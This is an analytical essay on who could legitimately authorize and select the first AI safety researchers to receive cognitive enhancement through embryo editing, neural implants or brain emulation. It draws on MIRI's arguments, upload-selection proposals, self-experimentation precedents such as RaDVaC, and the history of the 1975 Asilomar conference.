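# Who could legitimately authorize first access to enhancement for AI safety researchers

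## The proposal and the decisions it requires

Human enhancement for AI safety is a proposal to raise some people's mental abilities well beyond the present human range so that they can work out how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its supporters doubt that today's safety researchers can solve this problem without enhancement. They mostly discuss biological or surgical methods: selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adults' brain cells, and connecting brains to electronics. A more remote possibility is whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which a computer runs a model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would.

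Nobody is known to have enhanced a safety researcher by any of these means. If a method appeared, it would probably reach only a few people at first, and someone would have to permit it and choose them. That early access could matter a great deal if the recipients went on to design superhuman AI. The research community, national governments, international bodies, AI companies or scientific funders might try to make the decision. None of them has that authority today, and very few writers have asked which of them should. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy are an exception, asking whose brain to upload first. Most of the relevant argument comes from older disputes over other technologies and only partly applies here.

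*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses "enhancement" for technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what counts as normal, or that gives a person capabilities other people lack. It distinguishes enhancement from the use of tools. Using a calculator for a long multiplication doesn't make someone better at arithmetic, and by the same reasoning, using a good AI assistant doesn't change a researcher's brain. The safety proposals concern changes to the brain, or to the genes that build it, and aim at much larger gains than those from the attention-monitoring headbands that Erler and Müller describe as already in use.

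### Why enhance people at all

The fullest statement of the case is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an answer on the website that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. MIRI regards alignment, which means building an AI whose aims are good for people and stay that way, as solvable in principle but far out of reach in practice. It argues that people lack, above all, a reliable sense of when they are wrong, so a human researcher's confidence in having a solution is weak evidence that they have one.

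MIRI gives the example of alchemists, who repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they had discovered how to make gold, though it should be possible to tell that feeling from actually knowing how. People can usually recover from this sort of error, as a chemist with a bad theory can try another, but MIRI thinks that a mistake about superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Einstein, by contrast, reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed the effect. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice and correct their own rationalizations well enough that the plans they expect to work do work.

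MIRI argues against handing the problem to an AI, though it grants that this seemingly easier option is appealing. It says an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. It calls humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and a modestly smarter person would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. The enhanced researchers would need to be good enough to design a safe superintelligence, but would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

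The proposal depends heavily on the pre-aligned claim, whose support is an extrapolation. Very clever people have so far shared ordinary human motives, but this is weaker evidence about people more intelligent than anyone who has yet lived, and ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. MIRI accepts that any team tasked with creating superintelligence could suffer from principal-agent problems, in which people who act on behalf of others serve their own ends instead, and it calls worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable." Somebody would have to check the three conditions under which MIRI expects these difficulties to be manageable: the participants are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

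Neither MIRI's proposal nor its companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, names a body that would authorize the program, pick the team or run the institution. The companion page suggests that people have some chance of telling the truly kind from the somewhat sociopathic, and it invites funders, biologists, regulators and capable generalists to get in touch. It also gives a second reason for the program, which is that enhanced people who failed at alignment might still design better treaties and institutions, or speed up medicine and science so much that there would be no excuse for racing toward superhuman AI. MIRI writes that "humanity" should carry out such a program carefully, and that people can argue about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidized once they have stopped frontier AI development. It wants the halt first because it thinks enhanced researchers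 would need years or decades.

Putting the argument off makes sense as a way to hold a coalition together, but some of the work has begun. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment," with a budget of $2–4 million and recommendations due by the end of November. It presents enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI, and it invites research on the technology and philosophical work on how people should use it. Although the sum is small for biotechnology, a private funder is already deciding which enhancement projects to support, but not who would receive the results.

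Supporters also differ over how many enhanced people they want. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-founder of the nonprofit Berkeley Genomics Project, says he wants many people who are seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. On a normal curve, that is about one person in a trillion, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. He doesn't aim higher because he thinks that would add unnecessary risk. MIRI's text refers to a "crack team" in one place and to a large number of upgraded researchers in another. The number matters for first access because choosing a team of ten requires a selection committee, while enhancing a generation of thousands requires something more like public policy.

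Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen (2025) reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that several people had raised this concern with him (HIA, human intelligence amplification, is his term for enhancement). He had always taken the benefit of enhancement for granted and set out to argue for it explicitly. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, examines how enhancement could raise the risk. If the concern is at all justified, making people more capable is not enough, and somebody also has to care what they do afterwards.

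### The routes and where they stand

Embryo selection means testing several embryos from in vitro fertilization and implanting one with favorable genes. Embryo editing means changing an embryo's DNA. Companies already screen embryos for IQ and height as well as for disease, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Editing is still at the laboratory stage. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, uses stem cells from donated embryos to test which of its molecular editors might repair disease-causing mutations. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says the company has no interest in enhancement. Using an edited embryo to make a baby is illegal in the United States, and most scientists think any attempt would be premature.

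Benson-Tilsen nonetheless thinks the genetic engineering of embryos is the route that will work. His estimate of the gain can be reconstructed from existing genetic scores, which explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or about 0.35. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise expected IQ by at least a third as much, or about 3.3 standard deviations (50 points). This assumes that the correlation holds far outside the range where it has been measured, and even then the gain is less than half of the seven standard deviations he is after. Researchers also don't yet know how to give the engineered cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical marking that lets it develop into a healthy child, which he calls the main bottleneck. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics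 to help?* (2026) estimates that the child would then take at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, so even one conceived today would not begin to contribute until the 2040s.

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors already edit cells in living patients, though not to raise intelligence. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes how a boy born in 2024 with a metabolic disorder received a custom treatment that changed a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. The brain is much harder to reach, and raising intelligence would take many edits rather than one. Benson-Tilsen adds that editors damage DNA and that many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, so his optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations. Development would also be slow, because an experimenter might wait a year for one volunteer's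 result. The FAQ forecasts decades of work unless someone pays for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its author works on the embryo route and describes the piece as a collection of arguments in one direction, which is a reason to discount its pessimism about the alternatives somewhat.

Brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to a machine through implanted electrodes or sensors outside the skull. They are mainly therapeutic. In the studies that Erler and Müller review, most of them from before 2022, people with paralysis used interfaces to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs, and devices that also send signals back into the brain were still in development. Implants carry risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage. They also fall far short of what enhancement would need. Benson-Tilsen puts current implants below 10,000 connections and guesses that a major effect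 on problem-solving would take more than a million, while present electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. The FAQ estimates that each tenfold increase would take several years of research. Two increases would only reach a million, and nobody has shown that a million connections would make a person a better philosopher or mathematician.

Whole brain emulation would offer the largest enhancement, but its arrival is the hardest to predict. The AI safety researcher known as davidad has outlined a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about that plan, he argued that mapping the shapes and connections of neurons is not enough, because the proteins in their membranes determine how they handle signals. He gave about a 70 percent chance that labeling those proteins would be an obstacle.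 Lisa Thiergart, another participant, pointed out that attempts to emulate a tiny worm had run for more than ten years without finishing. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a 48 percent chance of brain emulation by 2039 from the prediction market Manifold, but another commenter replies that this is weak evidence because traders have little incentive to bet on distant questions. According to the FAQ, emulation will probably take longer than embryo engineering.

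### How the route changes the question

The phrase "first access for safety researchers" barely applies to the embryo route, because an embryo is not a safety researcher and cannot consent. *New cause area* (2026), another appeal for support, defines reprogenetics, the general name for this technology, as a means for parents to make genetic choices for their future children. No committee would therefore choose the recipients. According to the FAQ, the hope is that many families will use the technology and that some of the children will combine great intellect with wisdom and persistence, qualities that genetic selection may not be able to supply. The initial authorization is for a reproductive service. The choice of who works on AI safety comes about twenty years later and is much like hiring.

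This creates a difficulty for MIRI's safeguards. The institute wants people who start out visibly altruistic, which it can look for in an adult's record but not in an embryo. The route that Benson-Tilsen thinks most likely to work therefore rules out testing character before enhancement. An institution could still test character when hiring, but the enhanced people it turned away would keep their abilities and be free to work for someone else.

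Adults can consent, and an authorizer could in principle choose among working researchers. But a person who believes that everyone will otherwise die may accept a surgical risk that an ethics board would normally refuse. Consent after the first step is also a problem. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that once an external machine takes part in a user's decisions, it is doubtful that the user's agreement is their own. His model is speculative, assumes that valid consent must happen in the brain, and is not backed by an experiment. Still, MIRI wants enhancement to go slowly, which suggests a series of upgrades. Each new agreement would then come from a mind that the last upgrade had altered.

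If researchers are emulated, the choice of one person may determine who makes up the whole workforce. The uploading plan is attractive, as the dialogue about it explains, because one could run alignment researchers faster instead of finding ways to make them more productive. An emulation can also be copied. If the first upload went well, its operators would have little reason to repeat a long and costly scan on a second person when they could start another thousand copies of the first. Whoever chose the first person would therefore also have chosen the temperament and blind spots of every copy.

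The pre-aligned argument is also weakest for emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is much more likely than his other methods to produce altered or alien values. The deep brain structures that carry much of human motivation are more varied than the cortex and would take more science to model, so engineers might reproduce human reasoning before human motives. He also worries that a working piece of a brain model could amount to a major advance in AI. An authorizer who considered the matter only after an emulation was finished would miss that danger.

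### Four decisions

Talk of "authorizing" enhancement tends to run together four decisions that different bodies could make, and that call for different kinds of knowledge.

One decision is whether to permit the procedure at all. For embryo editing, institutions in the United States already make this decision. Origin Genomics says that it does only research, under an independent review board, which checks the ethics of studies on human subjects. A review board's approval does not cover making a baby. Congress would have to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering experiments with edited embryos, and Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to do so. None of this involves AI safety, and a regulator could license a procedure as safe for patients without considering what an unusually intelligent patient might do afterward.

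Permitting a treatment does not settle who should receive it. If it were lawful and scarce, a market would allocate it to the people who could pay. Giving safety researchers priority would require a rule and a way of deciding who counts as a safety researcher. Applying MIRI's conditions would also require judging candidates' character. The people best placed to recognize a good safety researcher are mostly other safety researchers, some of whom would be candidates themselves.

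The case for putting safety researchers first depends on their doing safety research, so an authorizer would also have to set conditions on what recipients may do, including whether they may work for an AI company, start one, or keep their findings secret. An adult could accept such terms in a contract, as people do when they take sensitive jobs, but a person who began as an edited embryo would not have agreed to them, and it is hard to see what could entitle anyone to bind that person to a career. For an emulation, the conditions would have to cover how many copies may run, at what speed, on whose computers, and with what access to the outside world.

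The fourth decision is whether to stop or reverse the program. An authority can stop approving new treatments whatever the route, but how far it can undo earlier ones also depends on the route. A surgeon might remove or switch off an implant, at some risk to the patient. Edits in an adult's brain cells would be difficult to reverse, and the genetic changes in a person who grew from an edited embryo are part of that person and may pass to the next generation. An emulation's operator can turn it off, but if the emulation thinks and acts as a person would, doing so may wrong a person. Turning it off also accomplishes little if a copy is running elsewhere.

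### Power, acceptance and right

Someone may be able to make these decisions without having any business making them. Three things are worth keeping apart.

Legal power covers whatever the law does not forbid. A clinic in a country with no rule against embryo editing would have the legal power to offer it there. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she worried about "genome-editing tourism," in which clients travel to wherever the rules are loosest. Undark also reports concern that, with few international safeguards, a determined company might decide for itself when the technology is ready. Neither the clinic nor the company would necessarily be breaking a law.

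A body has accepted authority when the people concerned treat its decisions as settling the matter. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, had the practical ability to do it but not acceptance, and he went to prison for three years. Acceptance can also be real but limited to a small group. In June 2025, about 100 people met to discuss the genetic engineering of children at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference center that serves the rationalist community, a group with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Everyone at such a meeting could accept a committee's choice of whom to enhance without people outside it doing so.

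Legitimacy here means rightful authority. A body has it when the people subject to its decision, including those who would have chosen differently, have good reason to accept that the decision is its to make. Legal power and wide acceptance are evidence of legitimacy, and a body with neither would struggle to claim it. But a government can pass a lawful measure it had no right to impose, and a popular institution can owe its popularity to secrecy. Good results do not establish legitimacy either. If a self-appointed group enhanced ten researchers who then solved alignment, it would have done the world an enormous service, but it would still have risked other people's lives without asking them.

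### Five tests

Philosophers disagree about what makes authority legitimate, but the choice of who authorizes enhancement cannot wait until they agree. Five tests cover most of what reasonable people would require of an authorizer, and they apply equally to a committee of researchers and a parliament.

- Do the people affected have a say? A body meets this test if it acts on a public mandate, meaning authority that comes from those people directly or through representatives who answer to them. Enhancement in the service of AI safety affects the recipients and any children born through it, and if its supporters are right about the stakes, it affects everyone else as well.
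- Is the body competent? It has to understand the medical risk and the safety research, and it needs some skill in judging people. These seldom come together. A medical regulator knows about infection and bleeding, and may have no idea whether a particular researcher's work on alignment is any good.
- Is it impartial? Those who choose should not stand to gain from the choice through money, status, power or a place on the list. An interest in the outcome does not prove that a decision is wrong, but it gives everyone else a reason to doubt it.
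- Can anyone call it to account afterwards? The body should have to give its reasons and open its records to people outside it, and those people should be able to correct it or remove its members. Good intentions at the start are no substitute, particularly if the recipients become better at argument than their overseers.
- Can it enforce its conditions and revoke its permission? A funder can withhold the next grant, which does nothing about an implant already in place. A national regulator can close a clinic at home and has no hold over one abroad. Once an emulation has left its operator's computers, revoking permission means finding every copy.

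The tests can conflict. The people who know most about safety research often have the most to gain from access, and a body that gave everyone a say could be slow and easily misled about the science. No formula combines the five tests into a score. Failing one can sometimes be tolerable if another body compensates for it and the decision is small or easy to undo. Enhancement is unusual in that its recipients may later outthink whoever authorized it, so an authorizer that cannot revoke its permission at the start may find it even harder to gain that power later.

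## The research community choosing its own members

AI safety researchers could try to decide among themselves which of them receive an enhancement first. A committee of respected people in the field, or just a group of colleagues who trust one another, would choose and would answer to nobody outside the field. Scientists have claimed similar authority before, most famously when molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set rules for genetic engineering. Nobody seems to have published a full defense of self-selection for enhancement. The best version of the case combines scattered remarks by people who want enhanced researchers with other scientists' arguments for experimenting on themselves.

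### Why researchers might have the right to choose

Researchers' main advantage in choosing is that they can tell who is good at the work. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so candidates have no record of success to show. MIRI's worry that nobody could check an AI's solution also applies to a human candidate's ideas. The best available evidence is the opinion of colleagues who have watched someone work for years and know whether that person drops a favorite idea when it fails. A government panel would have to ask those same colleagues. The decision might then in practice rest with a few unnamed advisers, whereas a committee of researchers that chose openly would at least be accountable for the result.

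Consent is another argument for letting the research community choose its own members. Adults may take risks with their own bodies, and safety researchers understand the purpose of the enhancement better than most volunteers would. It also seems more decent for people who want a dangerous procedure to undergo it themselves than to recruit poorer or less informed subjects. Researchers can add that no other body yet understands the task, but this would support their claim only until a government or an international agency had learned the subject.

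The argument from competence applies to only part of the decision. MIRI admits on its If Anyone Builds It site that it has no expertise in the relevant biotechnology, and a committee of alignment researchers would have to rely on a surgeon's assessment of the medical risks. The committee's members would also be candidates or friends of candidates. They might still choose well, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had chosen people for ability or out of loyalty.

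### Researchers who propose themselves or their colleagues

A few people have suggested candidates, all in informal writing about emulation. *Project "MIRI as a Service"*, a forum post about imitating researchers with language models, proposes, as an ideal, uploading "MIRI and some other productive groups," with their consent, and running thousands of copies at much higher speed. The hope is that this would solve alignment within years, if not months, but the post does not explain who would decide which groups were productive.

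*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a more personal plan, which is to train a program to imitate one person, with the help of recordings from that person's brain, until the program amounts to an emulation. The researcher who wrote it doesn't believe in "human values" that everyone shares, and advocates aligning an AI only with a particular individual. When a commenter raised the danger of unequal power, the researcher replied that the goal was "to become one of the early emulations" and to shape the culture and regulations that followed. The researcher would "fight to make it happen" and then probably upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, with everyone perhaps following eventually.

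The same researcher was willing to choose the first few batches for philosophical competence. A commenter objected that many people would oppose this because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's. Philosophical competence tends to go with atheism, for example, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented. The researcher's reply addressed other risks but not this objection.

Both forum posts start with the writer or a group the writer admires, and the second then extends to people with a similar outlook. Neither describes an application, a committee or a way to appeal. However, two posts are weak evidence about a whole field, and the participants in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* proposed nobody.

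### Whom to upload first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) set out a much more careful procedure. They assume that an emulation would start with its donor's memories, personality and values and would inevitably become superintelligent. Choosing the donor would therefore be like "deciding what sort of god we would like to have," and they want humanity to make that choice as a global community.

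They look for guidance in how institutions choose presidents, judges, astronauts, DNA donors and the first patients to receive animal tissue. They reject a popular election in a single sentence, saying it may work for a large country with at least a few checks and balances. They don't explain why, but presumably an upload might face no such checks. They prefer someone with the competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom that one legal scholar wants in a Supreme Court justice. Since the upload must also be a competent researcher, they compare the choice to NASA's selection of its first astronauts.

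Selection would take three stages:

- The project advertises worldwide, in many media, so that poor people hear of it too. Applicants read about the risks, give basic medical and personal details and write a short essay on their reasons. The project drops anyone who fails an obvious requirement, such as being between 21 and 65 and having no history of brain trauma.
- The remaining applicants take a long series of tests of personality, values and intelligence. The tests are tedious on purpose, to put off people who are only mildly interested, and staff help applicants who cannot read.
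- A small group lives with the research team for as long as the budget allows. Researchers watch how the candidates treat one another, teach them useful skills and give them time to withdraw. The first upload comes from those who are left.

Feygin and colleagues want a contented, friendly and charitable person who dislikes conflict, has little interest in power or tradition, and cares about everyone's welfare. They rank finding problems above solving them, because they expect that programmers can add problem-solving ability later. They exclude people with convictions for violent crime, significant brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They also exclude all members of the research team and their immediate relatives.

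They also conclude that the first upload should have experience in AI research and understand its dangers. If possible, they say, the project should upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, as a precaution against one emulation going rogue.

Choosing only from the research community fits badly with the worldwide search. A project that helped people who cannot read to take its tests, and then required experience in AI research, would have wasted nearly every candidate's time. Feygin and colleagues also hope for uploads from many cultures, which would be hard to get from one specialized field. Safety researchers with similar training might share blind spots, which would make them poor checks on each other.

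The choice is global only in that people anywhere may apply. The research team observes the candidates and apparently makes the final decision. This is self-governance by the people who build the technology, except that they may not choose themselves.

### Whether the ban leaves anyone to choose

The ban on staff and the preference for safety researchers are compatible if the people who build emulations are not the people who study AI safety. Feygin and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that staff would feel pressure to volunteer and that a team could not stay objective while emulating a friend, co-worker or relative. Neither reason applies to a safety researcher with no connection to the project.

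There might not be many of those. davidad works in both fields, and Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, spoke at the workshop where he presented his uploading plan. The plan would also need an enormous staff. He estimated that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, and the dialogue mentions 100,000 technicians. He would also recruit a machine-learning team, which might well attract people with AI safety backgrounds. In one passage, Feygin and colleagues extend the ban to all of these people by including anyone involved "in any capacity" and their families.

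The selection process would disqualify more candidates. If applicants must understand AI safety, someone has to judge whether they do, and most people qualified to judge are safety researchers. Those who helped choose would become part of the project and lose their own eligibility. So would anyone who designed the safeguards that Feygin and colleagues consider essential for the emulations. The more seriously the project took safety, the more of the field it would disqualify, starting with those who knew most about the risks of emulation.

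The field could divide early, with some researchers agreeing to build and judge while others stayed away to remain eligible. But this would give anyone who hoped to be uploaded a reason not to help make uploading safe. It would also do little for objectivity, because the ban doesn't cover friends and co-workers, and in a small field most candidates would be a friend or former co-worker of somebody on the team. Both rules can be formally met, but they would achieve their purpose only if the safety field were much larger than the part of it that worked on the project.

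### Scientists who experimented on themselves

Medical ethics has a precedent for giving insiders more latitude. *The Nuremberg Code*, the ten rules for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids experiments when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects."

Even without the "perhaps," the exception would be narrow, because it relaxes one rule and the other nine still apply. One of those nine forbids risk that exceeds the humanitarian importance of the problem, which would hardly restrain somebody who believes the problem is human extinction. Another requires that subjects be free to end the experiment when they feel unable to continue, and it is unclear what that would mean after a permanent edit to the brain.

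The Nuremberg exception also fits safety researchers poorly, because it applies to the people who run the experiment. A neurosurgeon who received an implant she had designed might appeal to it, but a safety researcher who had no part in the design would be an ordinary subject, however much they knew about AI. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the people whom the exception covers.

Self-experimenters have defended themselves on grounds of consent and expertise. *A new synthetic toll-like receptor 1/2 ligand is an efficient adjuvant* describes a 62-year-old researcher who tested on himself a vaccine ingredient he had helped design. According to its ethics statement, without coercion or dependency, "no other party is to be protected from unethical behavior." The same man injected himself with an experimental COVID-19 vaccine on March 6, 2020. The report on that experiment, *Designing a SARS-CoV-2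 T-Cell-Inducing Vaccine for High-Risk Patient Groups*, adds that as a renowned immunologist he could understand the risks. Both arguments are reasonable for one expert taking an injection in his own specialty.

Institutions do not always treat consent as enough, even when the risk is small. *Patient, study thyself* recounts the case of Sara Riggare, a Swedish engineer with Parkinson's disease who measured her own symptoms for a doctorate at the Karolinska Institute. Her experiments consisted of tapping a smartphone and using an e-cigarette. The dissertation committee refused to let her defend her thesis because she had no ethics approval for experimenting on herself.

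Ethicists can be more lenient when the experimenter is very ill. *Self-censorship* (2025) defends the virologist Beata Halassy, who treated her own cancer with viruses, on the grounds that the risk she took was plausibly reasonable. She had a life-threatening disease and few alternatives, and she might have lost the chance to benefit if she had waited for more research. A healthy safety researcher is in a different position, although one who expects AI to kill everyone soon might claim that their situation is the same.

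### The RaDVaC vaccine

The nearest parallel to a research community acting together is the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), whose members designed a nasal COVID-19 vaccine and took it without waiting for trials. In *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Iqbal (2020) describes co-founder Preston Estep alone in a private Boston laboratory, mixing five ingredients in ten minutes and inhaling the result from a spray bottle. By August 2020 more than two dozen members had taken the vaccine, according to the group's website, as quoted by Boing Boing (2020). In December Estep and the Harvard geneticist George Church put the number of testers at over one hundred in *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020), a letter to the journal *Science*.

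Estep and Church argued that avoiding standard trials and ethics boards let them improve their vaccine's design quickly, and that people were dying because of delay. RaDVaC's *SARS-CoV-2 Peptide Vaccine, Gen 10* (2021) warned readers in its terms of use that no ethics committee had approved the vaccine and that any use of it was self-experimentation. After regulators had cleared the first commercial vaccines, Estep told Times Higher Education (*US scientists taking home-made Covid vaccines*) that many of the world's 1.6 million COVID deaths might prove an "inexcusable" failure by experts who knew better. An AI safety researcher could use much the same argument to justify enhancement without waiting for permission.

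Guerrini, Sherkow, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Experimentation, Ethics, and Regulation of Vaccines*, called the belief that self-experimentation never needs review "legally and factually incorrect," because some of it counts as research on human subjects. Replying to Estep and Church, they pointed out that ethics boards had already handled self-experiments and trials with changing designs. In the same exchange, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Alison Bateman-House added that RaDVaC had run no animal trials or dosage studies and had no plan to record all its users or follow them systematically. The lack of systematic follow-up is a serious problem for the group's claim to a good short-term safety record, because people could have fallen ill without anyone counting them.

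In defense of RaDVaC, Estep and Church wrote that their first ethical duty was to avoid restricting access to "a privileged inner circle," and they published their designs for anyone to copy. Safety researchers who kept an enhancement for themselves could not use this defense, because they would be creating such a circle. They might have good reason to restrict access, since publishing instructions for a powerful enhancement could be reckless, but they would need to justify it differently.

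### What consent leaves out

A volunteer's consent can excuse harm to the volunteer, but even a vaccine trial may put other people at risk. Guerrini and colleagues worried that healthy people who trusted an unproven product would take more risks and so affect others, and they argued that risks to bystanders generally call for independent review. The whole purpose of enhancement for AI safety is to affect other people.

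Emulation affects some third parties directly. Feygin and colleagues note that a donor's memories contain other people's secrets, and they suggest also seeking consent from the donor's family and close relations. They also ask whether an emulation would have to honor a contract it had no part in signing. This is a problem for the whole argument from consent, because the emulation would do the work and bear the consequences, while the person who consented might do neither.

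The danger to everyone else is harder to estimate. In *3. Uploading* (2023), the forum writer RogerDearnaley argues that human uploads would not be aligned with other humans, because people aren't aligned with one another. Someone can have ordinary human desires and still care little about anyone else's. He thinks uploading might go well for whoever uploaded early and won the race to improve, and very badly for everybody else, including most of the other uploads. This directly challenges MIRI's view that humans are pre-aligned, at least when the gain in ability is very large.

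The researcher who hoped to become an early emulation answered a similar worry by planning to upload more than ten people, so that if some turned out to be sociopaths, the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This might work if the uploads had roughly equal power and the decent ones acted in time. But it does not protect biological people if the uploads agree among themselves.

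Defenders of self-selection could reply that people affect others without permission all the time. Nobody votes on who may study physics, even though a physicist might help build a bomb. This is a good reply for modest enhancements, because existing laws and institutions could probably handle a researcher whose abilities stayed within the range of people alive today. But they have never had to handle a thousand fast copies of one person. The argument from consent is therefore strongest for the enhancements that would help AI safety least.

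### Who belongs to the field

Even if safety researchers had the right to choose from among themselves, someone would still have to decide who counts as a safety researcher. A doctor needs a license, which a medical board can take away. AI safety has no license or register, so anyone can claim to belong.

People in the field disagree about which work counts. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one participant suggested that the field looks to Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, as it would to someone trying to solve ageing while a crowd of people said they agreed with him and then proposed treating cancer with radiotherapy. On that view, much of what is called alignment research misses the central problem. The same commenter thought it too strong to call the debate one-sided, given who takes part in it, and claimed that 95 percent of machine-learning researchers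 either see no alignment problem or expect to solve it easily. Another commenter replied by citing a 2016 survey of people in AI.

The choice of recipients could depend on which of these groups made it. A small circle around MIRI would probably favor people who share its pessimism about current methods. A vote of everyone with a job in AI safety would include employees of the companies that MIRI wants to shut down. If all machine-learning researchers voted, and the 95 percent figure were anywhere near right, they might see no reason to enhance anybody. Self-selection cannot settle which group should choose, because somebody has to draw up the list of members before they can decide anything.

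Every obvious rule for drawing up the list of members would favor someone. Counting publications would favor academics, counting jobs would let employers decide, and nomination by existing members would favor the well connected. Anyone can call themselves a safety researcher, and access to an enhancement would give people a strong reason to start. Even RaDVaC, a far smaller group, mixed scientists with "their friends or colleagues," in the words of Scientific American's *Do-It-Yourself Vaccines for COVID-19*.

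Nobody speaks for the whole field. MIRI can state its own position, and a company's safety team can state the company's, but neither can promise that other researchers will respect a committee's choice. The committee would have even less control over the people it enhanced. If one of them left to start an AI company, the committee could only object, and perhaps some former colleagues would stop talking to that person.

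## The 1975 Asilomar conference and the charge that scientists lacked a public mandate

Safety researchers who wanted to choose which of their own members got enhancement first could point to a precedent. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to resume a kind of genetic engineering that scientists had suspended because it might be dangerous. They reached agreement in three and a half days, and a US government committee adopted their terms the next day. Admirers have cited the meeting ever since as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Critics reply that nobody had given these scientists a mandate to decide what risks everyone else should bear. Neither side had enhancement in mind, so their arguments apply to it only by analogy.

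### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters, and it had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reconstructs what followed from archives, tape recordings and interviews. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA, so he had some stake in how people remembered them.

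Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island in June 1971. On June 28 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, and that fall he postponed the part involving *E. coli*. He also asked Pollack to help him organize a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses. About 100 scientists attended it at Asilomar in January 1973, and they found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

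By then joining DNA had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, two researchers asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who had not yet gone home voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also decided to publish the request.

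The Academy put Berg in charge. He met six other scientists he had chosen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. In July the group published a report calling on scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

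Eleven scientists signed the report, including some who had not been at the MIT meeting. Cohen had learned that the meeting included no plasmid experts, worried that the group would restrict his specialty in particular, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to endorse the report instead. The scientists were accepting restrictions, but they paid close attention to whose work would be restricted.

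The moratorium had no legal force, but Grace (2015) concluded in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone appears to have observed it, including scientists who thought it was a mistake. MIRI published her study of what people worried about AI could learn from the episode.

### Who came, and what they left out

Berg took suggestions for the February meeting but drew up the final list himself. He invited about 90 Americans and another 60 people from 12 other countries. The list followed from the 1974 report, which had called for a meeting of the scientists involved. No organization sent a delegate. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to file nothing until the meeting was over.

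Four lawyers were there as well. One of them, Dworkin, put the ratio of scientists to policy experts at about thirty-five to one in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). Some kinds of scientists were also scarce. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant from the Pasteur Institute, regretted the lack of ecologists with a global point of view. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little.

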